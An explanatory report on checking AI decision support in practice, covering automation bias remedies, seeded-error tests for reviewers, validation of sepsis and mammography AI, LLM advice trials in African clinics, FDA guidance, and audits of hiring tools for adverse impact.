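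People may also need to learn what a good explanation looks like. *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy* (Berger, Burton and colleagues, 2025) re-analysed the 74 papers behind the 2024 meta-analysis. Only 10 included conditions in which people learned the correct answer after each case. When people received explanations but no such feedback, they and the AI together did worse than whichever of the two was better alone, by 0.31. With both explanations and feedback, they did better by 0.30, although that estimate rests on 24 effects and is compatible with no benefit. No study had randomly assigned people to receive feedback or not, so other differences between the studies could explain the result.

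Being told the correct diagnosis is much clearer feedback than seeing one patient recover, which might have happened anyway. That could explain why this result seems to conflict with the finding that physicians learned so little from 60 outcomes. A hospital could give reviewers the clearer feedback by having them work through past cases and showing them the confirmed diagnosis immediately after each answer.

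### Warnings about doubtful advice

A warning directs attention to the outputs most likely to be wrong. Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2026) tested one in a second trial, *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*. Seventy-two physicians with AI training diagnosed six cases and could consult ChatGPT-5.1's recommendations, three of which contained serious planted errors. One group saw only the recommendations. The other also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on a benchmark and, for each case, a numerical rating with a red, amber or green light. The rating averaged judgements by three LLMs from different families.

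The group with warnings scored 7.6 points higher, but the 95 percent confidence interval was 1.4 to 13.9, so the true benefit could be very small. This is still the most direct evidence for any of the three remedies, because the trial randomised physicians and included advice that was known to be wrong. The physicians saw the light and the benchmark figure together, so the trial cannot separate their effects. Other LLMs may also detect errors that a person has inserted into good advice more easily than errors the advising model makes itself, since models from different families can make the same mistakes.

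A warning that worked in the trial will probably be less reliable in practice because fewer recommendations are wrong. Suppose the ratings flag 80 percent of wrong recommendations and 10 percent of right ones. If half of 1,000 recommendations are wrong, the same share as in the trial, the system flags 450, and 89 percent of the flags are correct. If only 5 percent are wrong, it flags 135, and 40 of those flags, or 30 percent, are correct. When seven flags in ten are false, doctors may learn to ignore them. They may also treat an unflagged recommendation as safe, although in this example 10 of the 50 errors have no flag. A hospital should therefore test the warning at a realistic error rate and count how often it leads doctors to reject right advice.

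Warnings are the remedy with the best evidence of reducing the effect of wrong advice. There is also direct evidence, and a plausible mechanism, for reducing deference by having people make their own judgment before they see the AI's advice, but the effect on accuracy depends on how good the AI is. The evidence for explanations is the least consistent. None of the experiments on these remedies followed clinicians through months of ordinary work, so a deployer has to measure whether its chosen remedy works for its own staff.

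### Running a seeded-error test

In a seeded-error test, a deployer plants known errors in AI output and counts how many its reviewers catch. The best source of errors is a record of mistakes the system has made. If there is no such record, experienced staff can write the errors. The set should include both false statements and omissions, such as a summary that leaves out a drug allergy. For each error, the testers write down the correct answer, how serious the error is and what counts as catching it. If a reviewer leaves a wrong dose in place and adds only a vague comment such as "please double-check", that should not count as catching the error.

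The reviewers should work with their usual screens, deadlines and references. They should know that tests take place, but not which outputs contain errors. If half the outputs are wrong, they will soon become suspicious and catch more errors than they would in normal work. Planting 40 errors at a more realistic rate of 5 percent requires 800 outputs, which would take four reviewers ten working days at 20 outputs a day each. A smaller team may have to accept a higher rate and treat the result as optimistic.

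Testers must also count how often reviewers overturn correct outputs, because a reviewer who rejects everything would catch every planted error. Other staff of similar experience should do a sample of the same cases without AI, so that testers can separate mistakes due to over-reliance from mistakes due to difficult cases. People who know which outputs contain errors should not grade the answers.

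Suppose the reviewers catch 30 of 40 planted errors, a catch rate of 75 percent with a 95 percent interval of about 60 to 86 percent. If 4 percent of the system's real outputs contain errors of this kind, then about 1 percent will still contain one after review, with a plausible range of roughly 0.6 to 1.6 percent. This estimate assumes that real errors are as easy to spot as the planted ones, which the deployer can check later against mistakes found in use.

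The interval is also accurate only if each error is a separate test. If one careless reviewer accounts for eight of the ten misses, the result reflects that person more than the team, and the true uncertainty is wider. The team should also look at serious errors separately. Reviewers might catch all 20 spelling mistakes but only 10 of 20 dangerous doses, which also comes to 30 out of 40. The catch rate for doses would be 50 percent, with an interval of about 30 to 70 percent.

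Forty planted errors are enough to reveal a serious problem but too few to compare remedies. A deployer would need about 250 in each group to have an 80 percent chance of detecting an improvement from 75 to 85 percent in the share of errors caught. Most organisations cannot run a test that large alone, but several hospitals or firms using the same product could run one together.

### Keeping planted errors away from patients and clients

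The safest test material is finished work with a known outcome. The testers copy it, remove identifying details, and run the test in a separate copy of the software that cannot send anything to a real patient, applicant, court or user.

| Work | A planted error | Where reviewers see it |
|---|---|---|
| Sepsis alert | A low score for a past patient who had sepsis | A copy of the record system that cannot send orders |
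| Job applications | A high match score for someone without a required licence | A copy of a vacancy that has closed |
| Legal brief | A real case cited for a point it does not support | An anonymised file from a closed matter |
| Code change | A missing check on who may open a file | A copy of the code that cannot reach users |

Removing names from a legal file may not be enough, because the facts alone can identify the client, so a firm may need to get the client's permission or use an invented case. Training exercises are another suitable setting. *Diagnostic reasoning with and without AI* (2026) describes one in which second-year medical students attended a lecture and then practised with an AI chatbot in a purpose-built web application.

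Testers should tag each planted error with an identifier hidden from reviewers. When the test ends, someone who did not run it should check that the number of errors removed equals the number planted, then delete the altered copies. Otherwise, a false summary could turn up years later in a search or in the data used to train another model. Testers should show each reviewer the errors they missed as soon as the test ends, so nobody leaves believing a false statement about a drug or a legal rule. Managers should use the results to fix the review process before judging individuals, since staff who fear punishment may reject good advice to be safe.

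Some deployers will want to plant errors in live work because people behave more naturally there. For a code change or a draft contract, the software can block release until a supervisor has removed the error. A hospital should not plant errors in advice about current patients, because a nurse may read a false dose on the screen and act on it before any block takes effect.

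## Testing a clinical system by its results

Even if reviewers catch most planted errors, their patients may do no better with the system than without it. To find out, a hospital has to compare patients whose care involved the system with similar patients whose care did not. The comparison reflects the effects of the system's errors, the errors staff corrected and the right answers they overturned, even if nobody knows why these happened. Outcome evidence can therefore justify using a system when nobody can check the reasons for its answers.

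A trial measures an average effect, so it can miss harm to a small group of patients when the system helps most of them. The result applies to the version of the software tested, as used by the staff and on the patients in the trial. Another hospital needs its own evidence, much of which it can collect before the system affects anyone's care.

### Local validation in order

Local validation means testing a system on the deployer's own cases before relying on it. Hospitals commonly install sepsis tools without doing this, according to *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026).

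The hospital first writes down which patients the system will score, who will see the scores, what they will do about them and which threshold will trigger an alert. If staff choose the threshold after seeing the test results, they can pick the one that worked best on those patients, and it will probably do worse on the next ones. They also need to decide what counts as a correct alert. Some models recalculate a patient's risk every 15 minutes, and a single high score three days before an infection may or may not count as one.

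Next, the hospital runs the system silently, scoring current patients without showing the scores to anyone treating them. A live sepsis score is hard to judge because its alerts can change the outcomes they predict, and a silent run prevents this. Testing on old records also avoids the problem and is quicker, but those records may include results that staff entered hours after the system would have made its prediction.

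The hospital then compares the scores with what happened. Someone who has not seen the scores decides which patients had the condition. Sensitivity is the share of patients with the condition whom the system flags, and specificity is the share of patients without it whom the system leaves alone. Neither figure tells a nurse how likely an alert is to be right. As with the warnings about doubtful advice, that also depends on how common the condition is. The share of alerts that are correct is

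(sensitivity × prevalence) ÷ [(sensitivity × prevalence) + (1 − specificity) × (1 − prevalence)].

The table applies this to 10,000 invented patients and a system with 80 percent sensitivity and 90 percent specificity.

| | 5 percent have the condition | 1 percent have the condition |
|---|---|---|
| Patients with the condition | 500 | 100 |
| Correct alerts | 400 | 80 |
| Patients without the condition | 9,500 | 9,900 |
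| False alerts | 950 | 990 |
| Share of alerts that are correct | 30 percent | 7.5 percent |

The system distinguishes sick patients from healthy ones equally well in both columns. Correct alerts fall by four fifths, but false alerts barely change because almost everyone is healthy in both columns. Whether 30 percent is acceptable depends on what follows an alert. It may be fine if a nurse does a two-minute check, but much too low if the patient is immediately given a powerful drug.

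The fourth step is to break the results down by patient group, which takes more cases than hospitals often expect. Suppose 100 patients in the silent run had sepsis and the system caught 80. It caught 70 of the 85 who spoke fluent English (82 percent) and 10 of the 15 who did not (67 percent). The second figure has a 95 percent confidence interval of about 42 to 85 percent, so the gap may be due to chance or may be much wider than it looks. To find out, the hospital would have to run the test for longer or pool its results with those of other hospitals.

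A test without failures can also make a system look safer than it is. As with the audit of 300 drafts described earlier, 300 cases without a failure are still compatible with a failure rate of about 1 percent, because a system with that rate has about a 5 percent chance of getting through all 300 without failing (0.99 to the power of 300). In a hospital that uses the system on 20,000 patients a year, that rate would mean about 200 failures a year. Ruling out a rate above 0.1 percent with the same confidence takes about 3,000 cases without a failure.

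The hospital tests the system in patient care only after the silent run. Ideally, it randomly assigns some wards or clinicians to use the system and compares their patients' outcomes with those of other patients. The silent run cannot show whether staff would ignore the alerts or would have acted without them.

### A sepsis model in four health systems

Epic Systems, which sells electronic health records, released a sepsis model in 2018, and hundreds of US hospitals adopted it. Epic reported an AUROC between 0.76 and 0.83. This is the chance that the model scores a randomly chosen patient who develops sepsis above one who does not, so guessing would give 0.5. The model did much worse on average when outside researchers, including Wong and others in 2021, tested it. *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support* gives a pooled figure of 0.65,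 and *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* reports that results ranged from 0.47 to 0.83. One suspected cause is that the model used antibiotic orders as an input. A doctor who orders antibiotics often already suspects an infection, so the model's scores partly reflected the doctor's suspicion.

Epic released a second version in 2022. It adds up the results of many small decision trees, and each hospital can adjust it using its own past patients. According to Epic, 95 organisations with 731 hospitals were using it by August 2025, while more than 100 organisations still used the original. Wong and colleagues tested the new version on 227,091 hospital visits in four health systems, all of which had adjusted it to their own patients. To compare the health systems fairly, the team set each one's threshold at the score that caught 60 percent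 of sepsis cases.

| Health system | Visits with sepsis | Threshold (0–100) | AUROC | Patients without sepsis who triggered an alert | Alerted patients who had sepsis |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| University of Michigan | 4.1% | 14 | 0.82 | 17% | 13% |
| Oregon Health & Science University | 6.4% | 29 | 0.85 | 12% | 26% |
| Emory Healthcare | 3.5% | 37 | 0.90 | 6% | 25% |
| MetroHealth | 1.8% | 35 | 0.92 | 4% | 20% |

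The new model beat the old one at every site. At the same sensitivity, only 7 to 14 percent of the patients the old model flagged had sepsis. But a hospital could not have predicted its own results from another's. A threshold of 37 worked at Emory but would have missed many more patients at Michigan. MetroHealth had the highest AUROC of the four sites, yet a smaller share of its alerts were correct than in Oregon, because sepsis was less than a third as common at MetroHealth. If sepsis had been as common there as in Oregon, and MetroHealth's rates of hits and false alarms had stayed the same, about half its alerts would have been correct.

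The 60 percent figure also excludes patients who met the definition of sepsis within an hour of arriving. Wong and colleagues left them out because their blood counts weren't ready yet, and Epic advises against using the score before then. At Michigan these patients made up 30 percent of sepsis cases, and counting them as missed lowers the share caught to about 42 percent.

If the software alerted nurses every time a score crossed the threshold, they would see more false alarms than the table suggests. Sepsis would follow within 12 hours for one in every 21 to 35 alerts. Silencing repeat alerts for eight hours reduces the number of alerts but does not make the remaining ones more accurate.

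The new model's alerts were live, while the old model's scores ran in the background. The team counted a patient as having sepsis only if a doctor had ordered both cultures and antibiotics. An alert could prompt a doctor to order both, which would make the alert look correct. Wong and colleagues acknowledge that this may have inflated the new model's accuracy. A large distortion seems unlikely, because sepsis rates stayed in line with earlier years and all four systems already had sepsis alerts, but it could still have given the new model a slight advantage in the comparison. The definition also left out patients with untreated sepsis, whom an alert could help most.

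This is good evidence that the model ranks patients usefully, and does so before doctors act. The AUROC was still between 0.80 and 0.90 when the team counted only predictions made before the first sign that a clinician suspected sepsis. But the study did not measure whether the alerts saved lives.

### A mammography trial that measured missed cancers

In Sweden, two radiologists normally read each screening mammogram. The MASAI trial (Mammography Screening with Artificial Intelligence) randomly assigned almost 106,000 women to either this procedure or screening supported by AI. In the AI group, software gave each examination a risk score and marked suspicious areas for the radiologists. The score determined whether one radiologist or two read the examination. The trial did not assess whether the radiologists understood the scores.

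*Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernstrom and Josefsson, 2026) reports the final results. The main outcome was the rate of interval cancers, which are found between screening rounds or within two years of the last one. These would include cancers missed because the AI gave false reassurance. The rate was 1.55 per 1,000 women with AI (82 cancers) and 1.76 without it (93 cancers). The researchers had decided in advance to accept the new procedure if they could rule out an increase of more than 20 percent. The 95 percent interval ran from 35 percent fewer interval cancers to 18 percent more, so the procedure narrowly passed.

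Lund University announced the result in *AI support in breast cancer screening* as "Fewer missed cancer cases". The count was lower by 11, but that difference could easily be chance. It is safer to conclude that the new procedure missed about as many cancers or fewer, while radiologists did 44 percent less reading.

Screening with AI also had higher sensitivity (80.5 percent against 73.8) with the same specificity of 98.5 percent. Diagnostic Imaging (2026) reports a larger gain in sensitivity among women with extremely dense breasts, from 60 to 71.1 percent. Sensitivity here is the share of all known cancers that screening found. By the published rates, screening found about 338 cancers with AI and 262 without, so the AI group had roughly 76 more cancers found at screening but only 11 fewer in the interval afterwards. Some of the other 65 would probably have been found at a later screening,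 when treatment might have been harder. Others may have grown so slowly that they would never have caused harm. Two years of follow-up is too short to tell which cancers were which, and the trial did not measure deaths from breast cancer.

Even so, MASAI provides evidence that the sepsis study could not, because it compared two ways of running a service and measured the women's outcomes. Its result applies to the whole procedure, including the rule for assigning a second reader. The trial did not test letting the AI dismiss low-risk images with no human reader.

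Kristina Lång, who led the trial, told the university that getting started is "a rather low bar", because it mainly involves connecting the software to existing IT systems. The sepsis results are a reason to add a silent run first. At a clinic with different scanners or a different mix of women, the same risk score could send too few images to a second reader.

### LLM advice in ordinary care

Most trials of LLM advice have given physicians written cases, like those in the previous section. *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, 2026) reports a randomised trial in real care, at 16 clinics in and around Nairobi, where clinical officers with a three-year diploma see most patients. The team randomly assigned 103 officers to work with or without a tool that used GPT-4o to read their notes during the visit and show a green, yellow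 or red signal with advice. They randomised officers rather than patients because an officer who had seen the advice for one patient might remember it when treating the next.

The main outcome was treatment failure within 14 days, meaning that a patient returned with unresolved symptoms, needed unplanned higher-level care, or had a safety problem such as a missed diagnosis. Physicians judged each case without knowing which group the officer was in. Treatment failed for 102 of 4,693 patients (2.2 percent) with the tool and 94 of 4,654 (2.0 percent) without it. After adjustment for clinic and officer, the odds of failure were 23 percent lower with the tool, but the 95 percent interval ran from 45 percent lower to 8 percent higher.

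The raw and adjusted results point in opposite directions, probably because the two groups were spread unevenly across the clinics. One clinic contributed 329 patients with the tool and 24 without it, while another contributed 90 with it and 585 without it. If failures were more common where more officers had the tool, the raw totals would hide a benefit. Neither result shows that the tool worked. The team designed the trial to detect a halving of treatment failure, from 2 to 1 percent. The adjusted estimate is compatible with anything from 13 fewer failures per 1,000 patients to one more. The reviewers attributed none of the six deaths and 27 hospital admissions to the tool, but Agweyu and colleagues say detecting modest differences in such rare events could take more than 100,000 patients.

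In the trial, expert reviewers were more likely to find an appropriate diagnosis and treatment plan in the records of officers who had the tool. *AI-based Clinical Decision Support* (2025), an earlier study of an almost identical tool in the same clinics, covered about 40,000 visits without random assignment and found 16 percent fewer diagnostic errors and 13 percent fewer treatment errors. Neither result establishes that patients benefited, or that the trial was merely too small to show it.

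*Does LLM Assistance Improve Healthcare Delivery?* (Abaluck, Pless and colleagues, 2026) gives a reason for doubt. Health workers at two clinics in Nigeria drafted a care plan for each patient and revised it after reading an LLM's feedback. A physician then examined and treated the same patient, and later rated both plans without knowing which was which. Academic physicians who read only the notes preferred the revised plans, but the physicians who had met the patients saw little or no improvement. Laboratory tests also showed little or no improvement. The revised plans dropped some malaria tests that would have been negative, but they added urine and anaemia tests that were also negative and did not detect significantly more illness.

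Neither a reviewer nor an LLM can tell from the record alone what the health worker failed to notice. The LLM can make a plan fit the notes better even when the notes are wrong. The Nigerian study does not show what would have happened to patients, because nobody used the LLM's advice to treat them. But it gives hospitals a good reason to compare an LLM's advice with test results and later diagnoses, as well as with an expert's opinion of the chart. Such comparisons are still uncommon. In *AI-Based Clinical Decision Support Systems in Primary Care*, a review of systems in clinical use, only five of the 11 studies reported any results for patients.

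### When US law treats advice as a medical device

In the United States, whether a regulator tests clinical software before a hospital uses it depends partly on whether a clinician can check the software's advice. The 21st Century Cures Act of 2016 exempts decision-support software from regulation as a medical device if it meets four criteria. It must not analyse medical images or signals such as a heart trace. It must work with medical information of the kind found in a patient's record or a clinical guideline. It must support a health professional's decision or offer recommendations. It must also let that professional "independently review the basis" for the recommendations, so that the professional does not rely primarily on the software.

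*Clinical Decision Support Software* (January 2026), nonbinding guidance from the US Food and Drug Administration, explains how the agency interprets these criteria. For software to meet the fourth criterion, the FDA recommends providing a plain-language description of its purpose, its inputs, its general method, the data its developers relied on and the results of validation studies. The software should also show relevant facts about the individual patient and point out missing or unexpected data. The FDA recommends this however complex the software is and whether or not it is proprietary, but does not ask for an account of the model's internal computations.

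The FDA considers no description sufficient for an urgent decision, because a clinician in a hurry is unlikely to have time to review the basis for a recommendation, and automation bias grows under time pressure. Its examples of devices include software that detects sepsis and raises an alarm. The National Law Review noted that the January text removed most of the language that made software for urgent decisions fail the third criterion automatically. The change hardly helps developers, since such software still fails the fourth. The AI in the Swedish trial would also be a device, because it analyses images.

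The FDA has become more lenient about software that gives a single recommendation, which is one of the main changes from the 2022 version, according to Hardian Health's *The FDA's 2026 Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Guidance Update*. The FDA still considers a specific output or directive to fall outside the third criterion, but it does not intend to enforce the device rules if only one option is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other requirements. For example, software may recommend one antibiotic based on a patient's symptoms, recent hospital stays and earlier antibiotics. It may also predict a patient's future risk of heart disease, but not the risk of a heart attack in the next 24 hours.

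One argument for this change is that requiring a list of options does not ensure that doctors think harder. In the experiment by Spitzer and colleagues, radiologists followed wrong advice most often when it came in a list. But someone has to decide that only one option is appropriate. If the software decides, a doctor who sees one antibiotic has no sign that the software ruled out another for a bad reason.

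### Whether a doctor can review an LLM's advice

None of the FDA's worked examples involves an LLM, so we can apply the rule to an invented one. A doctor asks an LLM which blood-pressure drug to give a patient with diabetes and kidney disease, and the decision can wait until tomorrow. The LLM recommends an ACE inhibitor, quotes a passage from a current guideline and lists the patient's latest kidney and potassium results. The vendor describes the product as searching published guidelines and reports that the product's advice matched specialists' choices in 88 percent of 2,000 past cases.

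The doctor can open the guideline, confirm the laboratory results and decide whether the passage fits the patient. If it does, she has a medical reason for the prescription that does not depend on the LLM. The 88 percent figure helps her less, because she can expect about 12 disagreements in every 100 cases but cannot tell from the figure whether this is one of them. She also cannot tell from the output that the LLM overlooked an old note recording that the same drug once made the patient's face swell. She would have to ask the patient or search the record herself.

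Two of the FDA's examples show where such a product could fail. In one, software ranks treatments for depression using a database of clinical studies. The FDA treats it as a device because it does not provide the full studies or identify those that best match the patient. An LLM that answers without sources would have the same fault, which it could avoid by retrieving and linking them. In the other example, software recommends follow-up after a mammogram. It fails partly because it does not give the doctor enough information about its development data to judge whether the results apply to her patients, and partly because it does not show which variables most influenced the recommendation. These faults are harder for an LLM vendor to fix. A vendor that builds on another company's model may not know what data that model was trained on, and the LLM's account of what influenced its answer may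 leave out something important, as the changed-fact experiments showed.

The answer therefore depends on what "basis" means. If it means the medical grounds for a recommendation, a doctor with enough time can review an LLM's advice when it comes with sources and patient facts she can check. But no plain-language description lets her review the basis if the word means whatever led the model to produce that advice. The FDA's text supports both readings, since the agency asks for guidelines and studies but also wants doctors to understand how the software applied its logic to the patient. The first reading is more workable and probably closer to the purpose of the law, which is to keep doctors from relying mainly on the software. That reading protects patients only if doctors carry out the review.

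The evidence from clinics is not encouraging. In the Kenyan trial, experts examined 1,000 of the tool's red alerts and rated about 92 percent of the advice as definitely or mostly safe and appropriate, but they considered the officers' decisions to follow or disregard it justified in only 28 percent of cases. In Nigeria, health workers followed about a third of the LLM's recommendations and were only slightly better than chance at choosing the ones that brought their plan closer to the physician's. *Safety of a large language model-based clinical decision support system* examined 1,469 records from the Kenyan clinics in 2024 and found harmful recommendations in 115 visits. Sixty-seven of those recommendations ended up in the final notes. But in 118 visits, the tool fully removed a risk in the clinician's original notes.

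These clinicians had less training than US doctors, and visits in the Kenyan trial lasted a median of 11 minutes. Specialists with more time might review the advice better. The FDA says that developers may sometimes need usability tests to find out whether their product meets the fourth criterion. A seeded-error test with the product's intended users would show this more directly than a description, and a hospital should ask the vendor for one. If the product is exempt from device regulation, the FDA will not have reviewed evidence that it works before the hospital buys it, and the hospital's own validation may be its first independent test.

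## Checking a hiring tool for whom it screens out

An employer can check a hiring tool by comparing how often it passes applicants from different groups, even if the vendor keeps the scoring method secret. If the tool passes 30 percent of one group and 21 percent of another, the employer has reason to investigate the difference. Employers rarely learn how rejected applicants would have performed, so they can't count the good candidates a tool missed the way a hospital counts missed infections.

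### What a recruiter cannot put back

Having a person make the final decision can do little to address concerns about screening software, although vendors and employers often cite it in response. In an invented example, an employer receives 1,000 applications from people under 40 and 1,000 from people aged 40 or over, and 250 people in each group could do the job well. The software passes 300 of the younger applicants, including 230 of the capable ones, and 210 of the older applicants, including 160 of the capable ones.

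Even a recruiter who read those 510 résumés, ignored age and judged every one correctly would pick 230 younger people and 160 older ones. Capable older applicants would have had about 70 percent of the chance of being picked that capable younger ones had. The earlier formula for final accuracy assumes that reviewers can correct some of the AI's errors, but they cannot correct the software's removal of 90 capable older applicants.

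The employer can look for capable people the tool rejected by reading a random sample of the rejected applications. In this example, 100 rejections from each group would include about 11 capable older applicants and 3 capable younger ones. Reading 200 résumés at ninety seconds each takes five hours. The reader should not see the scores, and the employer should mix in some résumés that passed so the reader doesn't assume every applicant was rejected. The sample can only identify people worth interviewing.

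### Calculating the adverse impact ratio

The adverse impact ratio is one group's selection rate divided by the rate of the group selected most often. Here the software selected 30 percent of younger applicants and 21 percent of older ones, so the ratio is 21 divided by 30, or 0.70. Under guidelines that US agencies adopted in 1978, a ratio below four-fifths, or 0.80, is generally evidence of adverse impact. The software would have had to select 30 more older applicants to reach a ratio of 0.80, and 90 more to select both groups at the same rate.

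With 1,000 people in each group, a gap this large would appear less than once in 100,000 audits if the software were equally likely to pass everyone. The 95 percent confidence interval for the ratio runs from about 0.60 to 0.82, so the employer can be confident that the disparity is real, but slightly less confident that the true ratio is below 0.80.

Suppose instead that the software passes 15 of 50 younger applicants and 10 of 50 older ones. The ratio is 0.67, which looks worse, but the evidence is much weaker. If both groups had the same 25 percent chance of passing, the numbers who passed would still differ by five or more in about three audits out of ten. The interval for the ratio runs from 0.33 to 1.34, so the software might favour either group. The employer should combine results from other vacancies that used the same version and settings before deciding whether the tool is at fault.

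Very large samples create the opposite problem, because the statistical evidence of a difference can be overwhelming even when the ratio of pass rates is close to 1. With a million applicants in each group, pass rates of 30 and 28.8 percent would differ by more than 18 standard deviations, which chance could not plausibly produce, yet the ratio would be 0.96. An audit should therefore report both the ratio and the strength of the statistical evidence.

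The result also depends on whom the auditor counts as an applicant. Leaving out people who lacked a required licence is reasonable if someone checked their licences. But if the software decided who met the minimum requirements, leaving out the people it rejected could hide the errors the audit should find.

In US law, a practice can be unlawful because of its unequal effect, known as disparate impact, even if nobody intended to discriminate. But a low ratio does not settle whether an employer broke the law, because the employer can defend the practice by showing that it serves a legitimate need of the job. That is difficult for an employer who cannot say what the software measures.

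### Auditing each stage and the final choice

Hiring usually involves several decisions, and an audit of one says little about the others. The table continues the invented example to the end.

| Stage | Under 40 | 40 or over | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software passes the application | 300 of 1,000 | 210 of 1,000 | 0.70 |
| Recruiter offers an interview | 60 of 300 | 42 of 210 | 1.00 |
| Manager hires the applicant | 12 of 60 | 6 of 42 | 0.71 |
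| Whole process | 12 of 1,000 | 6 of 1,000 | 0.50 |

The recruiter treats the two groups equally, which leaves the software's disparity unchanged. The manager appears to add another, but only 18 people were hired, so the 12 to 6 split could easily be due to chance. An employer that audited only its recruiters would find nothing wrong, and auditing only the software would miss any disparity that the manager added.

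Small gaps can also accumulate across stages. If three stages each have a ratio of 0.90, each meets the four-fifths guideline, but their combined ratio is 0.73, which does not. A later stage can hide an earlier imbalance, as when a recruiter notices it and interviews extra older applicants until the totals match. In *Connecticut v. Teal* (1982), the US Supreme Court held that a balanced final result does not excuse a discriminatory test that denied people a chance earlier in the process.

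### Paired résumés and proxies

The ratio shows that groups fare differently but not why. To test a possible cause, an employer can use the changed-fact method described earlier and submit two copies of a résumé that differ in one respect. If the tool ranks applicants against each other, the employer needs to test both copies against the same pool, since a rank depends on who else applied.

Changing only the applicant's name tests whether the tool responds to names, but not whether it responds to proxies, which are facts that tend to go with a protected characteristic. For example, a graduation year suggests age, and a gap in employment may reflect illness or time spent raising children. A tool that ignores names could still reject many people for such gaps.

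Suppose an employer runs 200 past résumés showing continuous employment through a hiring tool, then runs them again with a 14-month gap added (the numbers are invented). The tool passes 80 of the originals and 62 of the altered copies. The result changed for 26 applicants, 22 of whom passed only without the gap. Chance alone would produce a split this uneven about once in 2,000 tests. The gap therefore lowered the pass rate from 40 to 31 percent.

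This effect might not show up in the adverse impact ratio. If 30 percent of disabled applicants and 10 percent of other applicants had such a gap, their pass rates would be 37.3 and 39.1 percent, a ratio of 0.95. The penalty is serious for applicants with the gap, but averaging across each group obscures it. Employers also often don't know which applicants are disabled, so they may be unable to calculate the ratio. They can still run the paired test, then consider whether a gap predicts how well someone would do this job.

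People respond to employment dates too. Wilson, Sim and colleagues (2025) asked 40 people to rate work histories before running the experiment on AI recommendations in *No Thoughts Just AI*. The raters said they used the start and end dates to judge quality, so the team removed the dates from the main study. An employer that hides employment gaps from its software should consider hiding them from its recruiters as well.

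### Recruiters who receive biased recommendations

Wilson and colleagues tested whether people correct racial bias in an AI's recommendations. They recruited 575 US adults online and got usable data from 528, covering 1,526 screening scenarios. Each scenario described one of 16 jobs, half with average salaries of about $30,000 to $35,000 and half with $110,000 to $135,000. Participants saw five invented male candidates and had four minutes to choose three to interview.

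Two of the candidates were White. Another two were both Black, both Asian or both Hispanic, depending on the participant's group. Names and memberships, such as an office in an Asian student association, signalled race. The team matched these four résumés for quality. The fifth candidate lacked the right experience and was included to test whether participants were paying attention. Participants who avoided him had to choose two people from one racial group and one from the other.

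Each participant first chose candidates without AI, then completed three scenarios with simulated AI recommendations. One set of recommendations favored a White and a non-White candidate equally. Another had a moderate bias based on tests of three real language models. The third had an extreme bias, recommending both candidates from one group and neither from the other. Some participants saw biases that matched common stereotypes about race and status, while others saw the reverse.

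The table shows the estimated chance that a participant chose more White than non-White candidates.

| Simulated recommendations | Higher-paid jobs | Lower-paid jobs |
|---|---|---|
| None | 49% | 41% |
| Balanced | 49% | 54% |
| Moderately favour White candidates | 75% | 70% |
| Moderately favour non-White candidates | 25% | 23% |
| Recommend only White candidates | 90% | 85% |
| Recommend only non-White candidates | 9% | 14% |

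Without AI, or with balanced recommendations, participants chose candidates from each group at statistically similar rates. When the AI was moderately biased, their choices did not differ significantly from its recommendations. When it was most biased, they followed it slightly less closely but still chose the group it favoured in up to about 90 percent of scenarios.

Because everyone had to choose three of four comparable people, the 90 percent figure means that about 95 percent of favoured candidates got an interview, compared with 55 percent of the others. That is an adverse impact ratio of 0.58, where the lowest the design allowed was 0.50. The 75 percent figure, for moderate bias, corresponds to a ratio of about 0.71. That would also have fallen below the four-fifths guideline, even though the people choosing could overrule the tool.

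Distrusting the AI only partly protected participants from its bias. Among those who called its recommendations unimportant, the most extreme stereotypical bias changed decisions by 4 percentage points on average, but an equally strong bias against the stereotype changed them by 49. These participants may have recognised the familiar bias but missed the unfamiliar one. Hiring experience made no measurable difference, though few participants were likely to be full-time recruiters.

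The experiment has other limits. The four qualified candidates were nearly interchangeable, so participants lost little by following the AI and may have used its recommendation as a tie-breaker. Real recruiters often have stronger reasons to prefer one person, and they may have to defend the choice to a manager. They can also spend longer on a close decision, although Wilson and colleagues chose four minutes to reflect the pace of ordinary screening. The participants were online volunteers whose choices affected nobody's job. The study is good evidence that people can pass on an AI's bias in their own decisions, but employers have little reason to expect the 90 percent figure to apply to their own staff.

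Some participants took an implicit association test before screening, and others took it afterwards. The test times how quickly people pair words or pictures, here to measure associations between race and status. Some employers use it in bias training. Taking it first raised the selection of Black and Hispanic candidates for higher-paid jobs by about 13 percentage points. The overall interaction between task order and job type was statistically significant, but none of the individual comparisons was. Participants' test scores did not predict their choices either. The exercise takes only five minutes, but an employer would be unwise to rely on it instead of fixing the recommendations.

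### Human hiring and a field trial of AI interviews

Recruiters may discriminate when they work without AI, even though the study's participants chose evenly without it. Wilson and colleagues cite Bertrand and Mullainathan's 2004 experiment, in which résumés with White-sounding names received 50 percent more callbacks than those with Black-sounding names. In *Systemic Discrimination Among Large U.S. Employers* (2022), Kline, Rose and Walters sent about 83,000 fictitious applications to 108 large companies and found that distinctively Black names reduced the chance of a response by 2.1 percentage points. The fifth of companies that discriminated most accounted for nearly half of the lost responses, so an employer cannot judge its own recruiters by the national average.

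These experiments measured how real employers responded, whereas Wilson's participants knew that researchers were studying them. The fair comparison for a screening tool is therefore the employer's earlier record. If the employer's recruiters produced a ratio of 0.65 and the software produces 0.75, the software still needs improvement, but returning to the old process would be worse.

AI can also improve hiring when it gathers information and leaves the selection to people. In *Voice AI in Firms*, Jabarian and Henkel (2025) randomly assigned about 70,000 applicants for customer-service jobs in the Philippines to an interview with a human recruiter, an interview with an AI voice agent, or a choice between them. Human recruiters made all the hiring decisions. Applicants interviewed by the AI were 12 percent more likely to receive a job offer than those interviewed by a recruiter, 18 percent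 more likely to start work, and 17 percent more likely to still be employed after 30 days. Since the last two increases were almost equal, the extra people hired seem to have been about as likely to stay 30 days as the rest.

This result is compatible with the experiment by Wilson and colleagues because the two systems had different roles. The voice agent gave recruiters more material to judge, while participants in the experiment received simulated recommendations about whom to choose. The trial covered entry-level jobs at one recruitment company and does not show that AI can safely reject applicants before anyone has met them.

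### *Mobley v. Workday*

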